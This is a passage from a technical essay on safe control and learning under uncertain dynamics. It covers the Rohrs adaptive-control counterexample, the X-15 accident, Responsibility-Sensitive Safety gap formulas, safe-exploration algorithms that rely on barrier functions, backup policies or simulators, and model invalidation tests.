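rate = 0.35x − 0.5x² + k(x − 0.1)(x − 0.2), for any k.

If k = 5, people fall ill at a rate of 0.1 a week when nobody is infected, and the infected share still grows by 3.45 a week when everyone is ill. If people can catch the disease only from an infected person, the rate must be zero at x = 0, so k = 0 and only one curve remains.

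If cases may arrive from abroad, that no longer holds and the officials can't use it. They still know that the share can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. The rate therefore can't be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 1, so k must lie between 0 and 0.21. This puts the rate between 0.05 and 0.075 a week when half the population is infected. The officials get this narrow range from two measurements and the two limits on the share, but only because they also assumed a quadratic.

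With more variables, a condition such as "this rate is never negative in this region" has to hold at infinitely many points. Ahmadi and El Khadir handle this by fitting polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, and a computer can search for such sums efficiently using semidefinite programming.

Their method returns the single curve that fits best, whereas a safe controller has to allow for every curve that remains possible. The test for an invariant region checks that the dynamics never point outwards at the boundary. This is always necessary for invariance, but it is sufficient only under further conditions, for instance that the region is convex and its boundary well behaved. In a footnote, Ahmadi and El Khadir correct the claim in an earlier draft that the test is equivalent to invariance.

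### Choosing the next experiment

The later paper by Ahmadi and colleagues, which gave the precise form of the no-information argument, keeps the whole uncertainty class. It also assigns a cost to each starting state, and the problem is to find the safe state with the lowest cost. For a linear system with linear limits on the state and the unknown coefficients, this is a linear program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem to solve.

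Suppose the next state is a·x, the state must stay between −1 and 1, and the engineer knows that a lies between 0.5 and 2 and prefers larger starting values. The best safe start is 0.5, because a could be 2. If the system then moves to 0.6, a must be 1.2, and every start up to 0.83 is safe for one step. The algorithm picks the best safe start each time. It doesn't plan the whole series, because that would require knowing in advance how the system will respond.

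If every run must stay safe for two steps instead of one, about n/2 runs are typically enough to identify a system with n state variables. If a run must stay safe forever, one run is typically enough. For this last result, however, Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the initial class is compact, as Fu and Barmish did, and that every system in it settles down by itself, which already excludes the most dangerous candidates.

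The method extends to non-linear systems that consist of a linear part and a remainder with limited growth. For one-step safety, Ahmadi and colleagues can still compute the exact set of safe starting states under disturbances and measurement errors, provided both are bounded.

### Dynamics that the model leaves out

Every model of a machine omits something fast, such as the flexing of a shaft or the delay in a valve. Such effects are tiny when the machine moves slowly. But Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that these effects can destabilize adaptive controllers that had proofs of stability.

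The designer in their main example believes that the system is ẏ = −y + 2u. The real one contains an additional fast part, which makes it

[2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)]

in the notation of transfer functions, where s stands for differentiation. Left alone, the extra part dies away about 15 times as fast as the rest. The controller applies u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the reference signal that the output should follow, and it keeps adjusting the two gains to reduce the error.

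With fixed gains, the designer's model is stable for every k_y below 0.5. The real system is stable only when k_y is between about −17 and 0.5. At the lower limit, it oscillates at √259, or 16.1, radians per second. Rohrs and colleagues started k_y at −0.65, well inside the stable range, and the other gain at 1.14, and ran simulations at that frequency and others.

| Reference | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
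|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | seems to settle, then unstable |

The failures at 16.1 radians per second happen because the system's response lags by half a cycle at that frequency, so corrections add to the error. In the first run, the output diverged while both gains were still within the range that would have kept the system stable if they had been held fixed.

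In the last two rows, the gain drifts. The controller adjusts k_y by accumulating the product of the measured output and the error. A disturbance appears in both, so the product contains its square, which doesn't average to zero. Mårtensson's contemporaries had a similar problem with the sign-changing controller and sensor noise. Here the output looks steady for a long time while k_y drifts towards the value at which the real system becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A filter that reduces this disturbance to a tenth therefore delays the failure about a hundredfold but doesn't prevent it.

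A small disturbance bound is therefore no protection. A single number for the model error is not very informative either, because the error depends on frequency. The designer's model is wrong by about 1 per cent for signals at 0.1 radians per second and by 113 per cent at 16.1 radians per second. Designers of fixed controllers allow for this by keeping the gain low at high frequencies. The proofs for adaptive controllers instead relied on the assumption that the designer knew the relative degree exactly, but in this example she believes it is 1 when it is 3.

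The paper caused years of argument before it appeared in print. In a commentary published with it, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant reference contains only enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. In steady state, the output equals the reference whenever k_y + k_r = 0.5. The gains k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.15 satisfy this equation, but so do the unstable gains k_y = −18 and k_r = 18.5. The data don't favour the first pair, so any small disturbance can push the gains along the line k_y + k_r = 0.5.

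On this view, a better reference signal solves the problem. Åström argued that a sinusoid with a low enough frequency and a large enough amplitude determines both gains and prevents the drift. Where the operator can't choose the reference, he suggested that the controller monitor its signals and, when they aren't informative enough, either add small test movements or stop adapting.

Rohrs and colleagues had already replied to part of this in the paper. They agreed that informative signals can help, but warned that the controller may then tolerate only extremely small model errors and disturbances. Some of the signals that made their system unstable were also informative by the usual measure, but at the wrong frequency. Until someone solved the problem, they recommended adaptive control only where a known backup controller or some other "safety net" could guarantee stability.

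The two explanations are largely compatible. Åström's explains the slow drift better, and he is right that the failures are not inevitable. But his cure requires a "sufficiently low" frequency, and the designer can judge that only by knowing roughly at what frequency the omitted dynamics begin.

Later remedies require different amounts of prior knowledge. Nguyen, at NASA's Ames Research Center, modified the adaptation rule and applied it to Rohrs's example, but the added parameter has a limiting value that depends on the nature of the uncertainty. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* reports a controller that stabilises the system and follows a sinusoidal command without requiring knowledge of certain awkward features that sampling introduces. Åström had never doubted that this particular example could be solved, and this result shows that it can.

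### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967 an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft with an adaptive flight control system, broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a review by NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, calls it the only aerospace accident that killed crew on a vehicle with such a system.

At 10:34:01 Adams reported that he was in a spin. About half a minute later the aircraft came out of it, upside down and in a 45-degree dive, from which he might still have recovered. Seven seconds after that, with its gain high, the adaptive system entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The aircraft pitched more and more violently as it fell, and the loads exceeded 15 g.

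So the oscillation probably removed the last chance of recovery, but it didn't cause the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) reconstructed the flight data and simulated the control system. They attribute the accident to interactions between several systems and to oversights in the design of the pilot's interface, and offer new explanations for the controller's behaviour. It would be wrong to cite the crash as a case of adaptive control failing on its own.

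In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and its original controller, and designed a "provably correct" replacement. They consider the programme as a whole largely a success. The proof for their replacement controller, like those Rohrs criticised, holds for systems that meet its assumptions.

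### Bounds on what people will do

A car's controller also has to assume something about other drivers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into a minimum gap. For a car at speed v behind another at speed v_f, the gap is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car can count on braking at b or harder, and B is the hardest that the front car will brake. The formula assumes the worst on every count: the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B from the start.

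If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make the "proper response": within ρ seconds, it starts braking at b or harder and continues until the gap is safe again. As long as the four numbers are right, a rear car that starts with a safe gap and follows this rule won't hit the car ahead. The safe gaps therefore form a control invariant set like the cart's, but this one also depends on an assumption about another driver.

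That promise is why the name contains the word "responsibility". *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the aim is to guarantee that a car won't cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. If another driver brakes harder than B or hits the car from behind, that driver is to blame under the model, but the car's passengers can still be hurt.

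The values come from traffic law, regional customs and vehicle specifications, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), which gives an example set. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) lists three more, two of them taken from recordings of traffic. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the formula gives very different gaps:

| Values | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | B (m/s²) | Gap (m) |
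|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example set | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 34 |
| One traffic data set | 1.924 | 3.805 | 4.585 | 4.585 | 83 |
| Another traffic data set | 0.117 | 4.836 | 7.986 | 8.086 | 4 |
| Third listed set | 0.75 | 3.805 | 6 | 7 | 31 |

The formula is the same in every row, so proving it correct doesn't show whether 4 metres or 83 is right. Measuring a value in real traffic isn't enough to justify using it as a bound. For example, a response time of 0.117 seconds is too short for a human driver to react to anything unexpected, which suggests that the recordings it comes from don't measure the quantity the formula requires.

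Choosing B means deciding which behaviour the car may ignore. In the first row, the gap rises from 34 metres to 39 if the front car might brake at 10 m/s², and to 54 if it might be the racing car that brakes at 4 g. For a set of common driving scenarios, the standard IEEE 2846-2022 defines the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated cars must consider. These assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's slides on the final draft define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

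The bounded quantities depend on the scenario. The assumptions limit how hard the car ahead brakes when one car follows another, and the speed, response time and rate of turning of a person crossing the road. They appear as symbols, such as β ≤ β_max, and the developer has to supply the numbers. The slides mention only two regulations that gave any numbers at the time. A German rule lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN's lane-keeping rule treats any braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car itself as an emergency manoeuvre.

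The phrase "credible or measurable" leaves much to judgement. A pedestrian could suddenly jump into the road, and the rate at which this happens across billions of journeys is surely measurable. The slides still leave open whether a human driver would allow for it, and suggest that experience should decide. This is sensible, because a car that allowed for every possible jump could hardly drive past a pavement. But the resulting bound reflects how much risk people accept, and it is physically possible for a pedestrian to exceed it.

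The standard also doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car that applies the correct rule for following distance can still crash if it mistakes a lorry for a bridge.

IEEE has since added a companion document, IEEE 3321, which gives guidance on choosing, updating and validating values for the assumptions as a situation develops, and an amendment, 2846a, which covers further scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) reports that the approved draft went on sale in May and that the formal version was due over the summer. The working group's eight voting members are companies, among them Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. Several of these companies therefore vote on which assumptions to require and also choose the values for their own cars.

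## Safe starting points, backup actions and simulators in place of a model

Controllers that work without equations for the system still need some other knowledge to choose a safe first action, even though their designers sometimes describe them as needing no prior model. Depending on the method, this knowledge may come from a set of safe starting states, a trusted action, a person who can help or a simulator.

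### A barrier function in place of a model

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, present what they believe is the first algorithm to guarantee safety through online learning with neither a prior model nor a backup controller. The system is

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where the drift f is the motion of the state when the action is zero, and g determines what the action adds. Both are unknown. The designer does know a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The state stays safe if h never falls faster than a permitted rate α(h), which shrinks to zero at the edge.

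The algorithm learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process. If some action keeps h from falling too fast, even allowing for model error, the algorithm applies the qualifying action closest to what an ordinary controller would do. If no action qualifies, it tries the one that would be best for h if the model's errors were all favourable. It then measures the result and updates the model.

The trial action may be a bad one, so the algorithm has to learn quickly. It uses a known limit on how fast the state can move to calculate how soon the state could reach the edge. Dividing this time by the number of measurements it may need gives the interval between them. Suppose h is now 1 and can't fall faster than 10 per second. The state needs at least 0.1 seconds to reach the edge, so if the algorithm may need 1,000 measurements, it must take one every 0.1 milliseconds. If h starts at 0.01, it must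 take one every microsecond.

The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The action enters the equations linearly, f and g have finite slopes on bounded regions, the available actions are bounded, and the motion is defined for all time. No random disturbance acts on the state.
- The designer knows an upper limit on the speed of the state.
- The safe set is bounded, and the designer knows h and a Lipschitz constant for it.
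- In every state, some available action meets the condition on h with a margin ε to spare.
- Measurements of ẋ contain only independent Gaussian noise of known variance.
- The dynamics belong to the function space of a known kernel, and the designer has bounds on their RKHS norms.
- The state starts strictly inside the safe set, and the computer can measure and update as often as the theorem requires.

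Much of the knowledge that a model would contain is in h. In a cruise control simulation, Capone and colleagues use h = z − 1.8v, where z is the gap to the car in front and v is the car's own speed. Choosing this h assumes that the brakes are strong enough, because at the edge of the safe set the car can keep h from falling only if its deceleration is at least the closing speed divided by 1.8. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is 5.6 m/s². A car that can brake at 6 m/s² meets this requirement, but on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², no action can keep h from falling, however well the algorithm has learned the dynamics.

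The simulated car stayed in the safe set for all 100 seconds and stopped exploring after about six seconds. The algorithm used ten initial measurements to fit the kernel settings, and it could update its model every hundred-thousandth of a second. Capone and colleagues chose this interval by hand because the interval the theorem gives can be very conservative.

In a second simulation, a quadrotor stopped exploring after two seconds. Its controller started with part of the equations of motion, and the quadrotor's thrust could accelerate it at about 1,500 times gravity. That is enough to correct almost any mistake, so the result is weak evidence about real drones. In further simulations, Capone and colleagues limited the sampling rate. Failures occurred when the rate was low, though there were fewer than with random actions.

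### Learning from the last instant

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove that a single measurement is not enough to guarantee safety, even if the designer knows g. When the state is on the edge of the safe set, some possible drift pushes it out whatever the controller does. But under their assumptions, a record of the immediate past, however short, is enough.

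One of their simulations shows why. The system is ẋ = 1.5x + u, the state must stay between −0.2 and 0.2, and it starts at 0.1999. An ordinary controller applies u = −x, which is too weak, so the state moves outwards at about 0.1 per second. The safe controller doesn't know the number 1.5, but it knows its last action and can observe the resulting velocity. Because the drift is continuous, it can't have changed in an instant. If the controller lowers u by 0.15, the velocity must fall to −0.05, and the state turns back. In general,

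velocity just after = velocity just before + g(x) · (change in action).

The drift f no longer appears in the controller's formula. A model would predict the drift at every state, but this controller needs it only at the present state and gets it from a measurement taken an instant earlier.

Safe control still requires knowledge of what the controller's actions do. If their effect could be between half and twice the expected strength, the controller must lower u by more than 0.2 to be sure of turning the state back. If the assumed sign is wrong, lowering u by 0.15 makes the state move outwards at 0.25 per second, and the state crosses the limit in 0.4 milliseconds. Capone and colleagues' algorithm can learn the sign while it runs, but it needs time for extra measurements before the state reaches the limit.

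Ray and colleagues assume the following:

- The functions f and g are Lipschitz continuous, and there is no noise or disturbance.
- The designer knows the directions in which the actions push the state, and knows their strengths to within stated factors.
- The actions can push the state in every direction independently.
- The safe set is bounded, and the designer knows a smooth barrier function for it whose slope doesn't vanish where the controller needs it.
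- The controller observes the whole state continuously, and can change its action instantly and by any finite amount.
- The state starts inside the safe set with a chosen margin. (If it starts outside, the controller brings it back.)

Knowledge of the directions can be ordinary, as in the paper's example that a bicycle turns left when the rider steers left. The third assumption is much more restrictive. It excludes the cart, whose motor changes its velocity directly but not its position. It also excludes the paper's own vehicle examples, which have two or four state variables and a single steering angle.

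Ray and colleagues report that the four-variable vehicle had no violations while it learned to turn right over 500 episodes, unlike two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. This result is hard to interpret because, with the printed numbers, the barrier function is about −98,000 at the starting state, which would put the vehicle far outside its safe set.

### When sampling is too slow

In the one-variable example, the state starts 0.0001 from the limit and crosses it after a millisecond. The violation therefore occurs before a controller that measures every 10 milliseconds has two readings to compare.

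Starting further from the limit helps, but the drift can still change between measurements. Over an interval T it can change by up to LVT, where L is the drift's Lipschitz constant and V is the highest speed of the state. The controller has to add LVT to its safety margin, so it needs numbers for L and V. With infinitely fast sampling, LVT is zero and L matters only in the proof. For this reason, Ray and colleagues claim safety during reinforcement learning only in the limit as the sampling interval goes to zero.

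Very fast sampling makes velocity estimates more sensitive to sensor noise. If each reading may be wrong by up to e, a velocity calculated from two readings T apart may be wrong by up to 2e/T. With e = 0.0001 and T = 1 millisecond, the error can be 0.2, which is twice the true velocity in the example. A longer interval reduces this error but gives the drift more time to change, and for some systems no interval will be good enough. Ray and colleagues leave additive noise and discrete-time systems to future work.

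Continuity can also fail outright. If a gust hits the system or a wheel reaches ice, the drift changes abruptly and the last measurement no longer applies.

### One safe control and a way back to the start

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* deals with systems that random disturbances push about, such as a drone in turbulence. The learner chooses among control rules that differ in a few adjustable settings. It runs one rule many times, and estimates the probability that the state is in the safe region at each moment. It then uses kernel-based error bounds to certify similar settings and longer runs. The method starts without a model of the dynamics, but it assumes that:

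- at least one setting and duration are known to be safe with probability 1 − ε;
- at least one is known to end, with high probability, where somebody can reset the system to its starting conditions;
- the probability distribution of the state varies smoothly with time, position and the settings;
- the safety and reset probabilities belong to the function space of a known kernel, with known norm bounds;
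- the designer knows the boundaries of the safe region and of the region from which a reset is possible;
- the disturbances follow a standard random process (Brownian motion) and are independent from run to run.

The first assumption can be almost trivial, because if the system starts in a safe state, every setting is safe for a run of zero length. The learner can then lengthen its runs gradually. The norm bound limits how fast the probability of safety can fall, and so determines how much the learner may lengthen them each time. The paper calls knowledge of such bounds a "reasonable minimal assumption".

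Resets matter because the method needs many runs. For a sufficiently smooth system, trying N settings can take on the order of N³ runs per setting, so 100 settings could require a million runs each. Operators can usually reset a drone during training, but they can reset a batch chemical reactor only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

The guarantee applies to each moment separately, so the chance of completing a whole run without a violation can be much lower than 1 − ε.

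The method was tested only on a simulated object moving in a square with a patch of strong noise. After an exploration phase, every control rule steers the object back towards the start. This steering relies on knowing that the action directly sets the acceleration, although the learner has no model of this relationship. With ε = 0.1, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when the learner could explore without constraints. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would give an error of at most 0.25. The error is probably large because predictions return to zero far from the data, so the learner treats unexplored controls as unsafe. This errs on the side of caution, but it leaves the learner with little information about most controls.

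### An action that is always safe

*Learning When Not to Learn* (October 2025) gives the agent a harmless option instead. In each round the agent sees an input x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. This is a bandit problem, in which an agent learns only the reward of the action it took. The existing policy is known to earn a positive reward at x = 0, and an input's distance from 0, |x|, measures how unfamiliar it is.

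An agent that always abstains never learns what committing would have earned, so it has to commit somewhere. If rewards at different inputs were unrelated, an agent that committed successfully at x = 0 could still lose a million by committing at x = 0.1. The paper therefore assumes that the reward for committing is Lipschitz in x. If the Lipschitz constant is 2 and committing succeeds at x = 0, committing at x = 3 can't lose more than 6.

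Even this is sometimes not enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every input x lies at distance |x| = T. The reward for committing might be 1 everywhere, or it might be 1 − L|x|. The agent can find out which only by committing, and in the second case a single attempt loses LT − 1. With L = 1, the loss is T − 1, almost as much as the T the agent could gain over the entire run in the first case.

The algorithm abstains whenever |x| is greater than about ln T, where T is the number of rounds. Within that limit it divides the inputs into small cubes and commits in each one until the data show that the reward there is negative. For a million rounds the limit is 13.8, so with L = 1 a single mistake can lose about 14 units of reward. The algorithm allows harmful mistakes but limits their size, which makes sense for an agent that can recover its losses later, but not for a cart that must never hit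 the wall.

With n input dimensions, the total shortfall from the best choices grows at most like T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1), plus a term for inputs beyond the limit. If every constant is 1, the first term is 1.9 million for one dimension and a million rounds, whereas an agent that always abstains falls short by at most 1 million. The bound becomes useful only after about 25 million rounds, though the algorithm may do much better than its bound. The algorithm also needs to be given L and the noise level.

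Instead of the Lipschitz condition, earlier methods with a safe fallback mostly assume that the harm in any one round is bounded and that the fallback meets the constraint by a known margin. Suppose the permitted average harm is 1, the fallback causes 0.8 and the worst possible action causes 5. The agent can then try unknown actions in up to about 4.8 per cent of rounds without exceeding the permitted average.

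### Asking a mentor

An agent can also get the missing knowledge by asking for help, as it does from the advisor in Kosoy's work and the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work. *Learning When Not to Learn* calls this perhaps the most common approach in theoretical work on irreversible errors, and cites several guarantees that need only a limited number of questions. It objects that a human supervisor for every deployed AI system may be impractical, and that an agent may have to behave safely before help arrives.

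If the agent relies on a mentor, the designer needs knowledge about the mentor instead of the machine. The mentor's own actions must be safe in the situations where the agent asks for help, and the agent must recognise those situations. The mentor must also answer in time. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres if the mentor takes two seconds to answer, so it needs a safe action to take while it waits.

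### An aircraft cannot stop

In the bandit problem, abstaining does not affect the next input. An aircraft keeps moving whatever the pilot does, so the pilot has no harmless way to abstain, just as the drone cannot safely cut its motors in mid-air.

For an aircraft, the nearest thing to stopping is flying in a level circle. At 100 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the radius is v²/(g tan 30°), or about 1.8 kilometres, so the aircraft needs about 3.5 kilometres of clear space across. In a valley 3 kilometres wide, it would hit the mountainside. Circling also requires enough speed, working control surfaces and fuel, and an aircraft already in a spin, as Adams's X-15 was, can't begin the circle.

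Circling is therefore a backup controller that works only from some states and for a limited time. The learning controller has to hand over while the aircraft is still in one of those states. An engineer has to know the turning radius, the fuel consumption and the terrain to identify these states, so the method still needs part of the model it was supposed to avoid. But the engineer has to understand only one manoeuvre, and can choose one that pilots have flown thousands of times.

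In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to an earlier method that relies on an "emergency stop" action. They call assuming such an action exists restrictive, because it can in effect stop time in any state.

### A cautious policy as prior knowledge

Wendl and colleagues use a whole policy as the backup, a conservative one trained beforehand on recorded data or in a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, then learns a better policy on the real system, with a fixed budget for the total cost of unsafe behaviour in a run. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the conservative policy afterwards. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the conservative policy takes over.

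Suppose the cost budget is 10 and the run has already used 6. If we ignore the discounting of later costs, SOOPER can take an action whose further cost is pessimistically estimated at 3, but not one estimated at 5.

The estimate comes from the learned model plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β = 3, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and a maximum of 1 for both the cost and the kernel, the penalty in the safety theorem is about 8,900 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.0001 then adds about 0.9 to the cost of each step, so the conservative policy would take over almost at once unless the model were extremely accurate.

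SOOPER also trains on simulated runs in its learned model. A simulated run ends when the conservative policy would take over, and SOOPER then receives, as reward, a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned. This encourages SOOPER to find behaviour that earns more reward without triggering the conservative policy.

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, rewards and costs, and a known norm bound. It also assumes the conservative policy stays within the budget in every system the prior knowledge allows. If the policy comes from a simulator, the real machine must therefore be one of the systems the designers allowed for.

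Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on physical hardware and on two standard sets of simulated tasks, Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite. They report that it did substantially better than earlier methods on both safety and performance. The experiments used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the guarantee applies only if the networks' uncertainty estimates are reliable.

The guarantee limits only the expected cost of a run, so an agent can satisfy it and still have occasional collisions.

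### One number for the gap between simulator and reality

Vignola and colleagues also limit the expected cost of a run, but they choose their policies differently. Their algorithm randomly samples possible versions of the dynamics and looks for one policy that stays within a tightened budget in all of them. In their example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting tyres, and the algorithm rejects any planned route that hits a tyre in even one version. A separate constraint makes the car collect enough new information in each run.

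The prior knowledge consists of a nominal model μ, which can be a simulator, and a bound B on its error. For each component of the true dynamics f, the RKHS norm of f − μ must be at most B. It follows that

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ B√k(z, z)

at every combination z of state and action, where k is the kernel. There must also be at least one policy that stays within the budget, with some margin, for every system inside these limits.

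Suppose a simulator assumes that the cart weighs 4 kg when it weighs 3.6 kg. At full force, its prediction of the velocity after a tenth of a second is off by 0.022 metres per second. If k(z, z) = 1, the bound B on the error's norm must be at least 0.022, and probably more, because the norm also limits how quickly the error varies. If the simulator leaves out the extra force needed to start the cart moving, the error jumps as the push increases. Under a smooth kernel, no finite B bounds the norm of an error with such a jump, even if the simulator is accurate nearly everywhere.

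A very large B isn't a practical way to be careful. The larger B is, the more systems the initial policy has to handle, until no policy qualifies. The number of random versions in the theorem also rises extremely fast. For four state variables and a 1 per cent chance that no version is close to the truth, the part of the formula that contains B gives:

| B | Versions of the dynamics |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
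| 2 | about 13,700 |
| 3 | about 300 million |

A further term for the required accuracy raises all three figures. Vignola and colleagues say far fewer versions are enough in practice. They report safe and efficient exploration in simulations, including Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite, and on a real robot. For the more demanding simulated tasks, they use a set of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

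Vignola and colleagues say that their framework works with any source of prior information provided that "a meaningful bound on the discrepancy is available", so the user still has to supply B. The simulator's makers know which physics they left out, but not how worn a particular motor is. The machine's operator can compare it with the simulator only in states that are safe to visit, and the largest error may lie elsewhere, so the comparison can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough. To justify a value of B, the user would need a range for each uncertain parameter and a physical argument that the simulator omits nothing else important.

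Wendl and colleagues also describe the gap as a function of the state and action. An engineer could then say that a drone simulator is accurate in a hover but poor near the ground, which is easier to defend than one number for all conditions. Their proof still requires a norm bound.

| Method | Knowledge it uses | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Capone and colleagues | A valid barrier function, a speed limit, norm bounds | The state reaches the edge before the algorithm finds a safe action, or no safe action exists |
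| Ray and colleagues | The directions and rough strengths of the actions, continuous drift, very fast and exact measurements | A correction pushes the state outwards or comes too late |
| *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* | One safe control, a way to reset, smoothness, norm bounds | The first run is unsafe, or the learner certifies unsafe controls |
| *Learning When Not to Learn* | Harmless abstention, a Lipschitz constant for rewards | Abstaining itself does harm, or one mistake costs far more than expected |
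| Asking a mentor | A competent mentor who answers in time | The agent copies a harmful action, or has to act before the answer arrives |
| Wendl and colleagues | A conservative policy that is safe in every system considered, norm and slope bounds | The backup policy exceeds the budget, or takes over too late |
| Vignola and colleagues | A simulator, a bound on its error, a safe initial policy | A policy that is safe in every sampled system is unsafe in the real one |

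## Testing assumptions and acting when they fail

A bound may be wrong for a particular machine, whether it comes from physics, measurements or a standard such as IEEE 2846. Data from that machine can show that the bound is wrong but not that it is right, because the next gust or patch of ice may violate a bound that has held for years.

### What a test of a model can show

A robust controller works for every system that lies within a stated error of the engineer's model and receives disturbances of at most a stated size. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, note that the theory proves nothing about the physical machine. No experiment can show that the model covers everything the machine will ever do, so they test whether it covers everything the machine has done so far. They check whether some error and disturbance within the stated limits would together have produced exactly the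 recorded data. If no such combination would have, the model is wrong.

If some combination of error and disturbance allowed by the model would have produced the data, the engineer learns much less than if none would have. The error and disturbance that the test finds need not resemble the real ones, and a later experiment may still refute the model. Smith and Doyle therefore call "model validation" a misleading term, since one can only invalidate a model. Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, call a surviving model "unfalsified". They take the word from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation.

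The test assumes nothing about the machine, so it can refute a linear model even if the machine is nonlinear. But the test can be hard to carry out. Smith and Dullerud report in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation* that for some model structures the exact test is NP-hard, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. They derive an easier condition that proves the model wrong when it holds but is inconclusive when it doesn't.

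*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* presents a similar one-way test for systems with unknown equations. It uses old recordings to construct upper and lower limits on the dynamics. If the limits are correct, a new recording that no function between them could produce must come from a different system, or from the same system after a fault. A recording consistent with the limits could still come from a different system.

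### Blaming the mass or the wind

Suppose the model says that the cart weighs 4 kg, so a push of 4 newtons should accelerate it at 1 m/s² and a push of 8 newtons at 2 m/s². The measured accelerations are 1.15 and 2.25. Write δ for a constant fractional error in the cart's response to its motor, and w for the acceleration due to outside influences:

acceleration = (1 + δ) · force/4 + w

One engineer assumes that the labelled mass is correct and that wind explains the readings. With δ = 0, disturbances of 0.15 and 0.25 m/s² account for them, so a disturbance bound of 0.25 m/s² passes the test. Her colleague suspects that the cart is lighter than labelled. If he allows δ to be as large as 14 per cent, a disturbance bound of 0.02 m/s² also passes. The readings then imply that δ is between 13 and 13.5 per cent, which makes the mass about 3.5 kg.

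The data refute neither model, but the two lead to very different driving:

| | Blaming the wind | Blaming the mass |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound | 0 | 14% |
| Disturbance bound | 0.25 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² |
| Stopping distance to allow at 3 m/s | 2.57 m | 2.01 m |
| Possible drift while coasting for 10 seconds | 12.5 m | 1 m |

The original model, with no allowance for error, gave a stopping distance of 2.25 metres, so the same two readings make one controller brake earlier than before and the other later. If the colleague is wrong and the wind can push the cart towards the wall at 0.25 m/s², a cart that starts braking 2.01 metres away hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. If the first engineer is wrong, the cart stops half a metre early and stays farther from the wall than necessary when coasting.

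She could also allow for both an error of up to 14 per cent and a disturbance of up to 0.25 m/s². This requires no extra caution when braking, because the readings still rule out a cart heavier than 4 kg.

Smith and Doyle point out that, in general, an engineer can attribute the mismatch between prediction and measurement entirely to noise or entirely to model error, and that there is no theory for choosing the bounds. In practice, engineers run more experiments to separate the two. For the cart, a push in the opposite direction would help, because a lighter cart responds more strongly to both pushes, whereas a steady tailwind helps one and hinders the other. Letting the cart coast would measure the wind alone. A disturbance that appears only when the motor runs would be harder to tell from an error in the mass.

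The kind of error matters as well as its size. Without wind, the first reading requires a δ of 15 per cent and the second 12.5, so no constant δ explains both. If δ may vary from push to push, perhaps because a drive belt slips, no wind is necessary. In *A time-domain approach to model validation*, Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) developed tests that work directly on recordings over time, and Smith and Dullerud restate their condition for linear errors that may vary. At every moment, the sum of the squared discrepancies so far must be at most γ² times the sum of the squares of the signal that drives the error, where γ is the error bound. For the cart, the squared discrepancies sum to 0.0225 after one push and 0.085 after two, and the squared predicted accelerations sum to 1 and 5. The model therefore passes with γ = 0.15 and no disturbance. But a model that permits varying errors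 is harder to refute, and a controller designed for it must guard against more possibilities.

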